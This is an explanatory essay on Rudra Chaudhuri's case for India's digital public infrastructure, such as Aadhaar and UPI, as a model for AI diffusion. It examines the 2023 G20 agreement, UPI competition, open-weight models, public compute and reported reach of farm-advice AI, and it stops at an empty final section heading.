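# Rudra Chaudhuri on digital public infrastructure as a model for AI governance

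## Chaudhuri, India's digital systems and the 2023 G20 agreement

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared, interoperable digital systems, such as identity or payments, on which public bodies and private firms build services. Common standards make them interoperable, meaning that systems built by different organisations can work together. India runs some of the largest examples, and since 2023 its government has promoted them abroad as a model for other countries. Rudra Chaudhuri, a scholar of foreign policy, has argued for that model from outside government. He and his co-authors recommend what they call the DPI approach, which combines common technical design, governance and private participation. He has recently made a similar claim about artificial intelligence (AI). He told the news agency ANI, in Webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption*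 (2026), that the United States and China are trying to build the best engine, and asked what the point of an engine was without roads. He said India would become the example for much of the world in deploying AI. He does not mention DPI by name in the reported remarks, though he and his co-authors had earlier made a similar comparison between DPI and railways.

Chaudhuri came to technology from diplomatic history. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rudra Chaudhuri* page, he holds a doctorate in war studies from King's College London and became a lecturer there in 2009. The page also says he wrote *Forged in Crisis*, on India and the United States since 1947. From 2018 he led Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. There he convened the Global Technology Summit, which the centre hosts with India's Ministry of External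 Affairs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026) announced his successor in February. He has since joined the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), another New Delhi think tank, which lists him as a vice president.

### The three Indian systems

Aadhaar is India's biometric digital identity system. It links a number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, so that a bank or welfare office can check the person's identity. A government body, the Unique Identification Authority of India, owns and operates it. In *What is DPI?*, a Carnegie India commentary, Mohanty and Sahu (2023) put its coverage at more than 99% of adults.

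The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets customers of different banks and apps pay each other instantly. The National Payments Corporation of India, a not-for-profit company, runs the central system and sets the protocols, the shared rules for exchanging messages, which any qualifying participant can implement. Private firms, including Google, WhatsApp and Walmart's PhonePe, build the payment apps that customers use. UPI was handling over 12 billion transactions a month in February 2024, according to *The Future of Digital Public Infrastructure* (Varma, Matthan and colleagues, 2024), a paper Chaudhuri co-wrote.

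The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) is India's framework for sharing personal data with the person's consent. Unlike Aadhaar and UPI, it has no central operator. India first used it in finance, where a loan applicant can instruct a licensed intermediary to pass bank records to the lender. The intermediary cannot read the data it carries, and the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, issues the licences.

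People in the field often call these and related systems "India Stack", because a service can combine several of them. Varma and colleagues write that during the COVID-19 pandemic, India was able to set up emergency cash transfers and a vaccination platform in a matter of days. It already had an identity system, interoperable payments, a register linking people to their bank accounts and a way to issue digital credentials. A country that commissions a complete, separate system for each purpose would have had to build both from scratch.

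### Agreeing a definition in seven months

India took this experience to the G20, the forum of large economies, when it held the presidency in 2023. Chaudhuri (2023), in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure*, presents the resulting agreement as a surprise. When the G20's Digital Economy Working Group first met in February, few thought that twenty jurisdictions would agree on anything about DPI. The term had existed in its current form only since 2022. In April, after the leaders' chief negotiators met in Kerala, officials and experts told him that the group might at best manage a loose paragraph. Many negotiators had trouble understanding the idea.

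According to Chaudhuri, the change came at the working group's third meeting, in Pune in June, after which "a consensus began to emerge" among nineteen of the twenty teams. He does not name the twentieth. He credits a large Indian effort, with dozens of bilateral meetings alongside the formal ones, help from bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme, and demonstrations in which visiting ministers bought fruit and vegetables by scanning a code. On 19 August the digital economy ministers met in Bengaluru and published the agreed text.

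The G20 ministers' *Outcome Document and Chair's Summary* (2023) describes DPI as a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable. These systems can be built on open standards, and they give equitable access to public or private services across a whole society. Law and "enabling rules" govern them and aim to promote development, inclusion, innovation, trust and competition while respecting human rights. An annex sets out three components (technology, governance and community) and twelve suggested principles. Under governance, it lists institutions, laws and rules embedded in the technology itself. The word "public" does not require public ownership and can refer to public benefit and access under the oversight of public authorities.

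Chaudhuri's institute, Carnegie India, helped shape this wording. Mohanty and Sahu recount that it helped run a small workshop of policymakers on the sidelines of the Kerala meeting and supplied a draft definition for it. The final text is clearly based on that draft, and the differences show where governments wanted flexibility. The ministers replaced "digital solutions/technologies" with "systems". Workshop participants had worried that the word "solution" in procurement contracts tends to leave the buyer dependent on one vendor. The draft described DPI as interoperable and driven by open standards, whereas the agreed version says that DPI "should be" interoperable and "can be" built on open standards. The ministers also added security, equitable access, existing law and human rights.

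Other compromises are more explicit. The framework in the annex is "voluntary and suggested". DPI is an "evolving concept" that countries may tailor to their circumstances, call by another name, or extend to systems without the listed characteristics. The building blocks may be open source (code that anyone can inspect and reuse), proprietary, or a mixture. Chaudhuri writes that enthusiasts would have liked open source throughout, but many governments had private-sector interests to protect and needed proprietary systems named in the text.

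The record supports Chaudhuri on the main point. The G20 members unanimously agreed to the whole document except one paragraph on the war in Ukraine, which Russia rejected. The unidentified twentieth team had therefore agreed by August. The German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Gathers*, written just before the leaders' summit that September, also treats the agreement as a real consensus and a signature initiative of India's presidency, though one in "carefully caveated language". Unlike Chaudhuri's article, it says the principles will be hard to put into practice, because India's own record includes data breaches and worries about entrenching inequality. Digital Watch's *Digital Public Infrastructure* also reports unanimity, but it is a weaker check on his account because it borrows some of his phrasing.

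It is less clear how much the agreement settled. Chaudhuri accepts that nobody can enforce a G20 outcome document, but argues that a framework does not need enforcement. In his view, DPI needed recognition, a shared vocabulary and principles that separate good DPI from the "not-so-good". The text provides the recognition and much of the vocabulary. It is less useful for judging quality, because a government could call a closed, proprietary system DPI without contradicting the definition. Critics could cite the principles against such a system, but the principles are all suggestions.

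The 2023 agreement largely left out AI. The ministers' section on DPI briefly mentions avoiding algorithmic bias but contains no other rules for AI, which the ministers left as a topic for Brazil's presidency the following year. The German Marshall Fund thought the G20 was unlikely to make new commitments on AI because its members were too divided, and expected countries to write rules for AI in other forums, such as the G7. The agreement on DPI is therefore no evidence that the same governments would agree on how to govern AI.

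### From the G20 text to other governments

While the working group's talks went on, India also negotiated language on DPI into statements with its main partners, and Chaudhuri thinks each set of negotiations helped the other. In May 2023, in passages Chaudhuri quotes, India and the European Union agreed to make their systems more interoperable and to jointly promote privacy-preserving systems in developing countries. In June, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Joe Biden said they intended to provide "global leadership" on DPI and to set up a partnership to develop and deploy it. The statement startled companies in both countries, and some American firms were wary. Horizon 2047, a document with France, listed mobility, commerce and culture as the first areas for joint work and mentioned taking the approach to the Indo-Pacific and Africa.

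Officials also had to reconcile the wording of these statements with what their colleagues, often in a different ministry, were negotiating at the G20. Chaudhuri says this was sometimes an administrative nightmare, but he thinks it spread the idea through bureaucracies that would otherwise have ignored it.

India had proposed a One Future Alliance, a voluntary body to bring together governments, companies, donors, researchers and civil society groups working on DPI. Chaudhuri argued that after India's G20 presidency, this alliance, or another version of a global DPI institute, should be based in India, with Indian funding and a permanent right for India to appoint the chair. It would coordinate donors so that they did not pay for the same work twice, give technical help to countries that asked for it, and perhaps eventually manage a fund. He presented it as a multistakeholder body that could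 grow into a multilateral one, although giving one member the permanent right to appoint the chair is slightly at odds with that.

The ministers had been less enthusiastic about the alliance than his article suggests. In their August text, they welcomed India's plan for an online repository of DPI, but on the alliance they merely noted "the discussion initiated by the Indian Presidency". A report on the June meeting by the Indian site Cellit had paired the alliance with a "One Future Fund", which the August text does not mention. In November 2023 Modi launched the repository and a Social Impact Fund to help countries develop DPI. Biometric Update's *India launches 25M fund and global repository to spur DPI implementation* put the fund at $25 million. Digital Watch describes both launches as the follow-up to the G20 agreement, without mentioning the alliance. It is unclear whether India ever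 established the alliance. By 2026 it seems to have left little trace, and the repository and the Social Impact Fund had taken over some of its intended functions.

### Packaging the model for smaller countries

A shared definition does not explain how a small island state could build such systems. The February 2024 paper by Varma and colleagues addresses this problem. They begin by conceding that India's path may not suit countries unlike India, a point that promotional language in 2023 tended to omit. By their count, more than seventy-five jurisdictions have fewer than a million people. These places often lack the necessary engineers and have too few users to spread the fixed costs of a custom system. India's identification authority, by contrast, could assemble a small, highly experienced team and draw on a large domestic technology industry when it built Aadhaar.

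Other countries usually take a route like India's, but with more outside help. An agency hires a consultant through a tender, writes detailed specifications, runs further tenders, picks vendors and has them build the system. The authors estimate that this takes one to three years before a pilot can start, with heavy spending up front and a high risk of failure.

Their alternative is called "DPI as a packaged Solution", or DaaS. A package would contain a ready-configured core system for one function, such as identity, which a country could install on a public or private cloud. It would come with documentation, draft contracts, training, and templates for the necessary laws and supervisory institutions. Several certified companies would offer the same package, so a government could ask them for competing quotes, as it would when buying office software. The country would have its own copy and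 keep control of the data. Because the core would be open source, the country could later change supplier or take over the system itself. The authors think a pilot could begin within three to six months.

That comparison somewhat overstates how much time the package saves. The three to six months start once a country has chosen a use and found a committed sponsor, such as a ministry. The authors say elsewhere that a custom build can take two to three years to reach a pilot, but that figure includes the time needed to win political support and find the money, which packaging does little to shorten. Packaging should save time on specification and procurement, where tenders accumulate, and a small state would gain most there. But a packaged identity system still needs a law that gives the identity legal force, and a template only gives the legislature a starting point.

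The paper also reports no completed deployment. Its authors call the model a thought experiment and say that early readers were enthusiastic, including cloud providers, consultants and systems integrators, which are firms that would sell the packages. The authors disclose that three of the four helped to build India's DPI, but not which three. Pramod Varma was chief architect of Aadhaar, Rahul Matthan is a technology lawyer who advises India's finance ministry on DPI, and C. V. Madhukar runs a fund that helps countries adopt it. Chaudhuri is presumably the exception, since his biographical note lists no such work. Their experience makes the account of how procurement goes wrong more credible, but is less reassuring on whether other countries should want the packages.

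Chaudhuri hoped that the Quad, a diplomatic grouping of India, the United States, Australia and Japan, would provide the first customers and some of the money. *A Quad Initiative on Digital Public Infrastructure* (Chaudhuri and Gupta, 2024) proposed pilots in at least six countries within that year, with priority for the least populated. India would contribute the technology, and its partners would contribute their influence in remote places where India had less. Chaudhuri and Gupta estimated that a pilot in a country of under 10 million people should cost no more than $2 million, including training and adapting local rules. They based this on conversations with DPI architects, access providers and large cloud companies. If the estimate is right, India's entire Social Impact Fund would pay for about a dozen such pilots.

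Seven months later, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2024) were still seeking support for the proposal. In *The Quad Should Support Democratic Public Infrastructure*, published two days before the Quad leaders met in Delaware, they urged the four governments to agree on principles for governing DPI, draw up a shortlist of countries and create a task force of officials and experts. They expected Australia and Japan to insist on the principles before giving firm support. The price had changed slightly, to between $2 million and $3 million for a country of under 25 million people. Their argument had also shifted slightly, towards geopolitics. They said poorer states were choosing between expensive global vendors and cheap systems from firms that undemocratic governments sometimes subsidise, and that DPI would give these states a third option that they controlled.

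India's larger campaign had produced memoranda with at least a dozen countries by the end of its G20 presidency. In January 2025, Matthan (2025) wrote in *It's time to take stock of India's DPI globalization drive* that he and others had congratulated themselves too early, since agreeing to consider DPI is hardly a sign of success. He thought adoption might be going more slowly than they had hoped, though many countries had made clear progress. Matthan had every reason to prefer the more flattering count of joint statements, but he judged the campaign by adoption, which is a fairer measure.

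Neither Chaudhuri's 2023 article on the G20 nor the paper on packaged DPI discusses AI, but India now includes it in the digital systems it offers other countries. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *India's DPI export strategy evolves beyond identity and payments to AI* reported that Bhashini, an Indian language service, had its first foreign assignment, in Nepal. Its uses in India include a public complaints portal with a single microphone button. The user speaks, and the software detects the language, sorts the complaint and files it.

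## Open standards and competing firms, from payments to AI

In May 2023, many G20 negotiators were still struggling with the idea of DPI. Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) wrote *What is the DPI Approach?* to give them the language for it. The essay sets out the design and market principles behind the approach but does not mention AI.

They start from the problem of vendor lock-in. When one company builds a whole identity or payment system as a single block, the government depends on that company for every small upgrade. If the government buys its next system from another company, the two systems may be unable to exchange data.

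The essay offers four design principles against this. Systems should be interoperable, through common standards. They should be extensible, so that a government can add or replace one part without redesigning the rest. Governments should prefer "protocols, not platforms", so that nobody has to use a single product. Data should be federated, meaning that records stay with the organisations that hold them and there is no central store to breach or use for surveillance.

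Massally and colleagues think public systems cannot reach a whole population without private firms, so under the market principles, firms should build the services and find the users. Governments should keep the market open to start-ups as well as large companies, and should leave the specifications to "truly independent technical standards organizations" to stop powerful firms from capturing the standards.

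### One payment, two banks and two apps

UPI shows how much of this works in practice. Suppose Asha wants to send Ravi ₹500. They use different banks and different apps, and neither bank runs either app. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) described the steps of such a payment in a first draft, *Unified Payment Interface API and Technology Specifications* (2015), and in an early rulebook, *Unified Payments Interface Procedural Guidelines*. App firms such as Google connect to the network through a sponsoring bank.

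1. Asha enters the amount and Ravi's payment address, which looks like an email address. The part after the @ sign identifies the provider that issued it.
2. She types her PIN. A piece of NPCI software inside the app captures and encrypts it, so that the app cannot read it.
3. The bank sponsoring her app checks that the request comes from her registered phone and passes it to NPCI.
4. NPCI asks the bank sponsoring Ravi's app which account his address stands for.
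5. NPCI sends a debit request to Asha's own bank. The bank checks her PIN, takes ₹500 from her account and confirms.
6. NPCI sends a credit request to Ravi's bank, which adds ₹500 to his account and confirms.
7. NPCI reports the result to both sponsoring banks, and Asha's app tells her that the payment went through.

The specification also defines what happens when a step fails. If Ravi's bank is offline after Asha's bank has taken the money, NPCI tells her bank to reverse the debit. If Ravi's bank replies but the reply is lost, NPCI provisionally treats the payment as accepted and queries the bank up to three times.

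NPCI standardises the messages, addresses, digital signatures, PIN capture and error handling, while firms compete on what the customer sees. The 2015 draft described possible apps that would remind people of bills, or issue an address that only one merchant could charge, up to a set amount. Apps also compete through cashback and other promotions.

Control of the rules is much less dispersed. NPCI runs the central system, sets the protocols, approves every bank and app, and can audit them. Under the early rulebook it can also fine or suspend members. It has its own app, BHIM, and has been investing in it, according to Outlook Business. This makes NPCI quite different from the independent standards body in the essay. The slogan about protocols and platforms does not quite fit either, because UPI is both. The accounts stay with the banks, but the messages in Asha's payment all go through one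 company.

### In what sense UPI is open

An open standard is a specification that anyone can read and build to. Open source concerns the code, and open access means any firm that meets the conditions can join the network. A system can have one of these without the others, but promotional writing about DPI often treats them as the same thing.

UPI is most open in its standards. NPCI published its draft specification and asked for comments, although it owns the intellectual property and can amend the rules by circular. NPCI's white paper *Unified Payments Interface (UPI)* calls the system "open infrastructure" and describes its technology as based on open source. But building with open-source components is different from publishing the finished system's code, and the early rulebook gives outsiders no right to that code. This does not disqualify UPI as DPI, because the G20 text allows proprietary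 components. Customers of any participating bank can use UPI, but a firm that wants to offer an app needs both a sponsoring bank and NPCI's approval, which seems reasonable for a network that moves money out of people's accounts.

### Two apps with 77% of payments

The claim about competition is easier to test. In October 2026 PhonePe handled 45.1% of UPI payments and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Their combined share had fallen to 77% from 85.1% two years earlier.

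NPCI has been trying to limit this concentration since November 2020, when it announced that no outside app should carry more than 30% of payments. NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021) explains how the cap would work. NPCI counts successful payments over the previous three months and credits each one to the payer's app. An app gets a first warning at 25% and a second just above 27%. Above 30% it must stop signing up new customers, though existing customers can keep paying. NPCI may grant an exemption of up to six months, during which the app can accept up to half its usual number of sign-ups. According to Deccan Chronicle, the cap does not cover banks' own apps.

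NPCI has never enforced the cap against the two leaders. It first gave existing apps until the end of 2022, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to 31 December 2026. Business Standard's sources expect a third, shorter extension, though NPCI has not yet decided. The two leaders' combined share rose from 80% in 2021 to 86% in May 2024, by Outlook Business's figures, then began to fall.

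Part of the difficulty is that apps need income to win customers, and UPI has not been earning them a merchant fee. Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026) reported in September that a fee would apply to some merchant payments above ₹2,000 from 15 October. The fee has still not taken effect, and Business Today's *MDR on UPI likely to come into effect after UP elections* (2026) now expects it after five state elections due before March. Free payments are good for shopkeepers, but they favour apps whose owners, such as Google and Walmart, can afford to wait for a return.

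New firms have nevertheless entered the market. Navi and super.money, two apps launched about two years ago, had a combined 5.5% share by May 2026, and NPCI plans to let small apps release some features before large ones do. The largest apps have lost share unevenly. Google Pay lost 5.5 percentage points in two years and is close to the 30% limit, while PhonePe lost 2.6 and would need more than eleven years to reach it at that rate.

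UPI works well at preventing lock-in but less well at encouraging competition. Customers can change apps and keep the same bank account, and no app company can force its terms on the payment system. Still, most people have stayed with one of two apps.

### The argument over what is public

IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, sees a more basic problem than market share. Gurumurthy, Chami and Sanjay (2025) argue in *Recovering the ‘Public’ in India’s Digital Public Infrastructure Strategy* that open, interoperable design and a level playing field "are not enough". They say the state pays for the foundations while private firms collect most of the gains, above all from data.

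Gurumurthy and colleagues draw their evidence from health and farming. According to a researcher they interviewed, people could get vaccinated during the pandemic only through a government portal that automatically created a health ID for them. They call this kind of exchange a "data fee" for a service people were already entitled to. In farming, the agriculture ministry signed more than ten agreements with private companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, around a system linking farmers' IDs to land and insurance records. Gurumurthy and colleagues criticise a "glaring lack of consultation" with farmers. They recommend licence conditions on the use of shared data, support for small firms and cooperatives, and a say for the people whose data the systems hold.

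The defence of the current model comes mostly from people in the payments industry, who were responding to worries about concentration, not to this brief. Sameer Nigam, PhonePe's chief executive, told a Business Standard conference that his company's share deters nobody, because UPI has 450 million users and there are another 600 million people to win. His co-founder Rahul Chari said that apps are completely substitutable and that the risk to the system from a large app failing is "a solved engineering problem". When NPCI granted the second extension, Vishwas Patel, chairman of the Payments Council of India, an industry body, predicted that the market would resolve the matter within two years. He said that blocking the leaders would have slowed UPI's growth.

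Patel's two years are nearly up, and both leaders are still over the limit. Chari is right that users can switch apps, though someone with only one app would have to register with another before paying during an outage. Neither point helps a farmer whose records are in a state database, since there is no rival database to move to. However, the worst outcomes the brief describes in farming, such as predatory lending based on shared data, are foreseen risks rather than documented cases. The brief's argument is strongest where the state requires people to take part, and UPI is a weaker example because people choose their payment app.

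Massally and colleagues had also warned of capture by powerful firms. They differ from IT for Change mainly on the remedy. They trust independent standards and competition, while IT for Change wants public control over data and the income from it.

### What AI could standardise

Advocates of open networks took the idea to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's information technology ministry (MeitY) summarised their session in *Experts Discuss Role of Open Networks and Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026). Speakers proposed that the future of AI depends on DPI and open networks as well as on better models, and gave examples from healthcare, agriculture, science and public services. They credited India's combination of consent-based data sharing, interoperable platforms and open participation. News On AIR (2026), the state broadcaster's news service, adds that they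 called for affordable, multilingual AI and concluded that open networks could take it from pilots to the whole population. Neither report mentions a particular protocol, so it is unclear what AI's equivalent of a UPI message would be.

An open standard for AI might cover the requests that programs send to models. Many suppliers already accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, which serves as a rough common format. A developer can often switch suppliers by changing the web address, access key and model name. This makes switching easier, but UPI's market shares suggest that easy switching alone will not spread customers among many firms.

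Connections between AI agents and services look more like UPI. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as booking a ticket, on someone's behalf. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to give AI applications a common way to use outside tools and data, and Google followed in 2025 with a protocol for messages between agents. An agent becomes more useful as more railways and clinics accept its requests, just as a payment network becomes more useful as more banks join. Someone who only asks a chatbot questions gains little from other people using a compatible one.

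Data formats are another candidate, and the one closest to India's existing systems. If hospitals recorded test results in the same way, any approved AI service could read them, but a shared format would not improve the quality of the records. IT for Change's *Steering DPI & AI Innovation Towards Public Value Maximisation* (2026), a note for a discussion held alongside the summit, points out that old land records are unreliable in some places. It also argues that a few corporations control the large datasets, advanced chips and computing power behind AI, so building DPI on top of them risks vendor lock-in, the problem the DPI approach was supposed to solve.

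Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, offer a partial answer. A government with its own copy can move the model from one hosting company to another. But some advocates say openness requires more than downloadable weights. Gimpel and Taneja (2026), of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, write that their organisation's standard also requires developers to publicly license the full training data, and they warn against "open washing", or calling a system open when it is not. They also report an Indian start-up founder's complaint that large technology companies still benefit disproportionately from open resources because smaller developers lack the means to use them.

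### Payment messages and model answers

The comparison with payments is weakest here, because none of these standards would make two models interchangeable. A payment request has a few fixed fields and few possible outcomes. Ravi's bank has either added ₹500 or it has not, and ₹500 from one bank is worth the same as ₹500 from another. NPCI can therefore test a new app against the specification before letting it join.

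Two AI models can give different answers to the same request while both comply fully with the protocol. For example, if a public complaints service uses AI to sort reports, a standard can require the model to choose from a list of departments, but it cannot ensure that every model sends a complaint about a broken pump to the right one. A government that changes models has to check this itself, ideally by running old complaints through the new model and comparing the results with the correct departments.

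Switching is already fairly easy for work like this, because the answers are short, the agency has past cases to test against, and the model does not need information from earlier requests. The same is true of extracting names and dates from forms. If models become commodities, as some people expect, it will probably happen first in tasks like these. Switching is harder when a developer has spent months adjusting instructions to suit one model, or relies on a supplier's own tools and stored conversation history. It is hardest for agents that carry out long tasks, because a new model may use the same connections correctly and still make different decisions.

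## Public provision of AI and whom it reaches

Chaudhuri's remark about engines and roads depends on his prediction that AI models, whether Chinese, French or American, would at some level become commodities. He made the prediction in the December 2026 interview carried by Webindia123. If he is right, owning the best model will matter less, and countries that can get models into use will gain the advantage. He called India the "impact centre" for AI, where diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, would happen at scale. He wants to judge AI by whether it changes the lives of farmers, educators and businesses.

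Either half of this argument can fail on its own. Models could become cheap and similar without reaching villages, and India could build excellent digital public infrastructure but still depend on foreign companies for everything that runs on it.

DPI is the obvious candidate for the roads, but Chaudhuri does not seem to have made that link in public. Others in his circle have. Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who set up Aadhaar, describes AI diffusion as the next step after DPI. His main evidence, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In India, Language Is AI’s Next Infrastructure Challenge*, is how long three AI advice systems took to build. The first, for farmers in Maharashtra, took nine months. A version for Ethiopia took three months, and one for livestock with the dairy cooperative Amul took three weeks. Nilekani explains the shorter times by saying that "learning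 compounds", though the projects also differed in size and purpose.

Pramod Varma, Chaudhuri's co-author on the packaged DPI paper, gave a more technical reason at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026), he said that software can call every component of India's DPI directly, and that a billion people now generate digital records that others can verify. An AI system needs both because it has to look things up and then act. Varma also predicted that in ten years, countries that put AI on top of DPI would have done "10x or 50x better" economically than countries without it. He called the prediction bold and offered no calculation for it.

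Hans Wijayasuriya, who spoke for Sri Lanka's government at another session, was more careful about the order of work. He wanted clean data, reliable connections between systems and capable institutions in place before AI was added. A government without them would get little from Varma's formula.

### Chips, data and languages

India's government has begun to supply some of the inputs itself, mainly through the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Saibal Chakraborty of the Boston Consulting Group said that more than 38,000 GPUs were available at under $1 an hour each. He described this as treating AI as shared public infrastructure, and thought it would help start-ups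 in neglected fields such as climate and education.

The mission also runs AIKosh, a repository of datasets and models for developers. Chakraborty said it gives innovators controlled access to government data, and that the state of Telangana has built its own equivalent. He wanted accountable public institutions to decide who can access which data, because data that is valuable to a start-up can also be sensitive for the people it describes.

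Bhashini, the language service that India has taken to Nepal, is a separate government project. It translates text, transcribes speech and reads text aloud in more than 22 Indian languages, according to IBTimes India. Someone who cannot read can therefore ask a government service a question and hear the answer.

Bhashini is the closest of these to the DPI approach, since many applications can call one shared service. The computing programme is closer to an ordinary subsidy. Only one start-up can use a GPU at a time, so an official has to decide whose project should get it. UPI rarely requires such a choice, because one more payment takes almost nothing from other users. Datasets in AIKosh can also serve any number of developers at once, although privacy may justify limiting access. The number of GPUs on offer doesn't show how many are in use or what start-ups have built with them.

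India tried to extend the same idea to other countries at the summit. A working group led by India, Egypt and Kenya had spent the previous months on access to computing power, datasets, models and talent. ThePrint's *Aadhaar, UPI & beyond* (2026) reported that more than 35 countries took part. The Carnegie Endowment lists two main results. One is a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI resources, which the summit's final declaration adopted. The other is MAITRI, a platform meant to connect governments and researchers to the building blocks of AI so that countries do not have to start from nothing. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who worked on both, traces them directly to the principles behind Aadhaar and UPI.

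The declaration attracted 91 signatories, but Jeremy McKey, a fellow at Harvard's Ash Center who attended the summit, is unsure how much that number means. McKey (2026) points out in *India & the Olympics of AI* that the aim of promoting access to AI resources was broad enough for the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Cuba and Iran all to endorse. He also objects to the word "democratic", because access across countries is different from democratic control within them, and an authoritarian government can spread AI quickly too. The G20 text on DPI had also won agreement by leaving governments a great deal of room. But sharing a payment standard costs little, whereas fulfilling a charter to share computing power requires somebody to buy the chips.

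### Sixteen million farmers

Chaudhuri's favourite evidence for diffusion is from farming. In December 2025 he said that 16 million Indian farmers were receiving AI-driven guidance on crop decisions in 19 or 20 languages (Asianet Newsable, 2025). He did not name the programme, and his figure does not match those for any of the best-known programmes.

| Service | Reported reach | Languages |
|---|---|---|
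| AI monsoon forecasts, 2025 | 38.8 million farmers, by text message | 5 |
| Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot | 9.3 million questions by December 2025 | 11 |
| MahaVISTAAR, Maharashtra's advice app | Over 2.5 million farmers, according to the state | Several |
| Bharat-VISTAAR, a national adviser | Launched in February 2026 | 2 at launch |

He may have been adding together figures for several services, or quoting a number he had heard at a meeting. Nobody can check whether those farmers followed the advice or gained from it until someone identifies the programme.

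The monsoon forecasts are better documented than the example Chaudhuri chose, and they support his argument more strongly. TelecomTalk's *Indian Government Deploys AI Technologies to Boost Farm Productivity and Support Farmers* describes how the agriculture ministry and its research partner, the Development Innovation Lab, combined two AI weather models with 125 years of Indian rainfall records. One model, NeuralGCM, came from Google, and the other from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The combined system estimated when the rains would reach each area, which matters because farmers who sow too early can lose their seed if the rains then stall. The ministry texted the estimates to farmers in 13 states through its existing portal. India used foreign models but delivered the forecasts through its own public infrastructure, a distinction Chaudhuri also draws.

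Government call centres then surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. Between 31% and 52% said they had changed their land preparation or sowing because of the forecast, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. That is a useful result. *From Pilots to Proof* (2026), an article from the food policy research institute IFPRI, proposes judging farm AI by farmers' decisions instead of by the number of apps. But the changes are self-reported, and the reported figures include no comparison with similar farmers who got no forecast and no data on harvests or income. The economist Michael Kremer, who directs the Development Innovation Lab, has estimated that such forecasts could bring farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends, and Vota (2026) enthusiastically repeats the figure in *India Just Proved A Better Way to Build AgriTech Solutions*.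 That estimate is a projection by someone involved in the work, and nobody has measured the return among the 38.8 million farmers.

Services that farmers have to seek out reach far fewer people. Kisan e-Mitra answers a little over 8,000 questions a day, or roughly one a year for every 38 of India's about 110 million land-owning farmers. In Maharashtra, officials said in February that MahaVISTAAR was serving more than 2.5 million farmers, according to Digital Watch's *AI Meets Agriculture*. Four months later, *AI Farmer* (Pawar, 2026) reported that the app had just passed a million downloads. Some farmers may use the service without downloading the app, but the gap makes it unclear what officials meant by "serving". NITI Aayog, a government think tank, similarly titled an article *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*, although 140 million can only be the number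 of people the service hopes to reach.

Farm advice can still be a good use of AI. India has fewer than one agricultural adviser for every 750 farmers, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), and most farmers have no expert to call. The same paper notes that text messages have had modest effects at low cost. An AI adviser has to do better than text messages to justify the extra cost, so comparing the two would be more informative than another count of users.

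Sunil Wadhwani, whose non-profit Wadhwani AI builds such tools, spoke at the Carnegie India event where Chaudhuri gave his figure. He praised India as the best example of AI for public good, but said that very few AI applications had truly scaled, particularly in developing countries. In his experience, the technology is only a fraction of the job, and promising tools fail because their designers ignore how clinics, schools and government offices work.

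### Borrowed engines

The claim that models are becoming commodities is well supported for everyday uses, because open-weight models stay close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models at the start of December. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October.

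A delay of that length hardly matters to a service that translates complaints or explains a crop subsidy. It matters more in cybersecurity, where an attacker with the newer model may have the advantage for half a year. So Chaudhuri's prediction is already close to true for most of the uses he talks about, but a government could not rely on it for everything.

Cheap models do not make India independent, however. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, who co-chaired another of the summit's working groups, argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that India has to pursue both frontier research and diffusion rather than choose between them. Otherwise, she said, it will be spreading imported intelligence with no guarantee that the supply will stay open. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, compares this dependence to colonial trade, when India exported raw cotton and bought back finished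 cloth. In Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he says India now exports data and imports intelligence. Raghavan has a commercial interest in this view because Sarvam builds its own models, but Ghosh has no such interest and her worry is much the same.

Open-weight models partly address concerns about relying on foreign AI developers. An Indian ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it for as long as it is good enough, but the developer can stop publishing new ones. The strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, which is awkward for the Indian government, which has spent years reducing its dependence on Chinese technology.

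Chips are the harder problem, because the computing that the IndiaAI Mission subsidises runs on imported GPUs. Many of the new data centres also belong to American companies. ImpactAlpha's *India is a testing ground for ‘good AI’ infrastructure and inclusive applications* lists commitments worth billions of dollars from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as a partnership between Nvidia and the Indian engineering group Larsen & Toubro. Chaudhuri is aware of this dependence. In the December 2025 interview he recalled India's unhappiness with its place in the Biden administration's rules on chip exports, which President Trump's government later scrapped. He said India's future as a data centre hub would need a pragmatic replacement for those rules. By his count, more than ten semiconductor projects are under way in India, but they are unlikely to replace Nvidia's best chips soon.

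McKey saw the same tension at the summit, where speakers praised sovereignty while India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains. He thinks many middle powers worry more about relying on foreign platforms than about being locked into a domestic one.

### What governments should pay for

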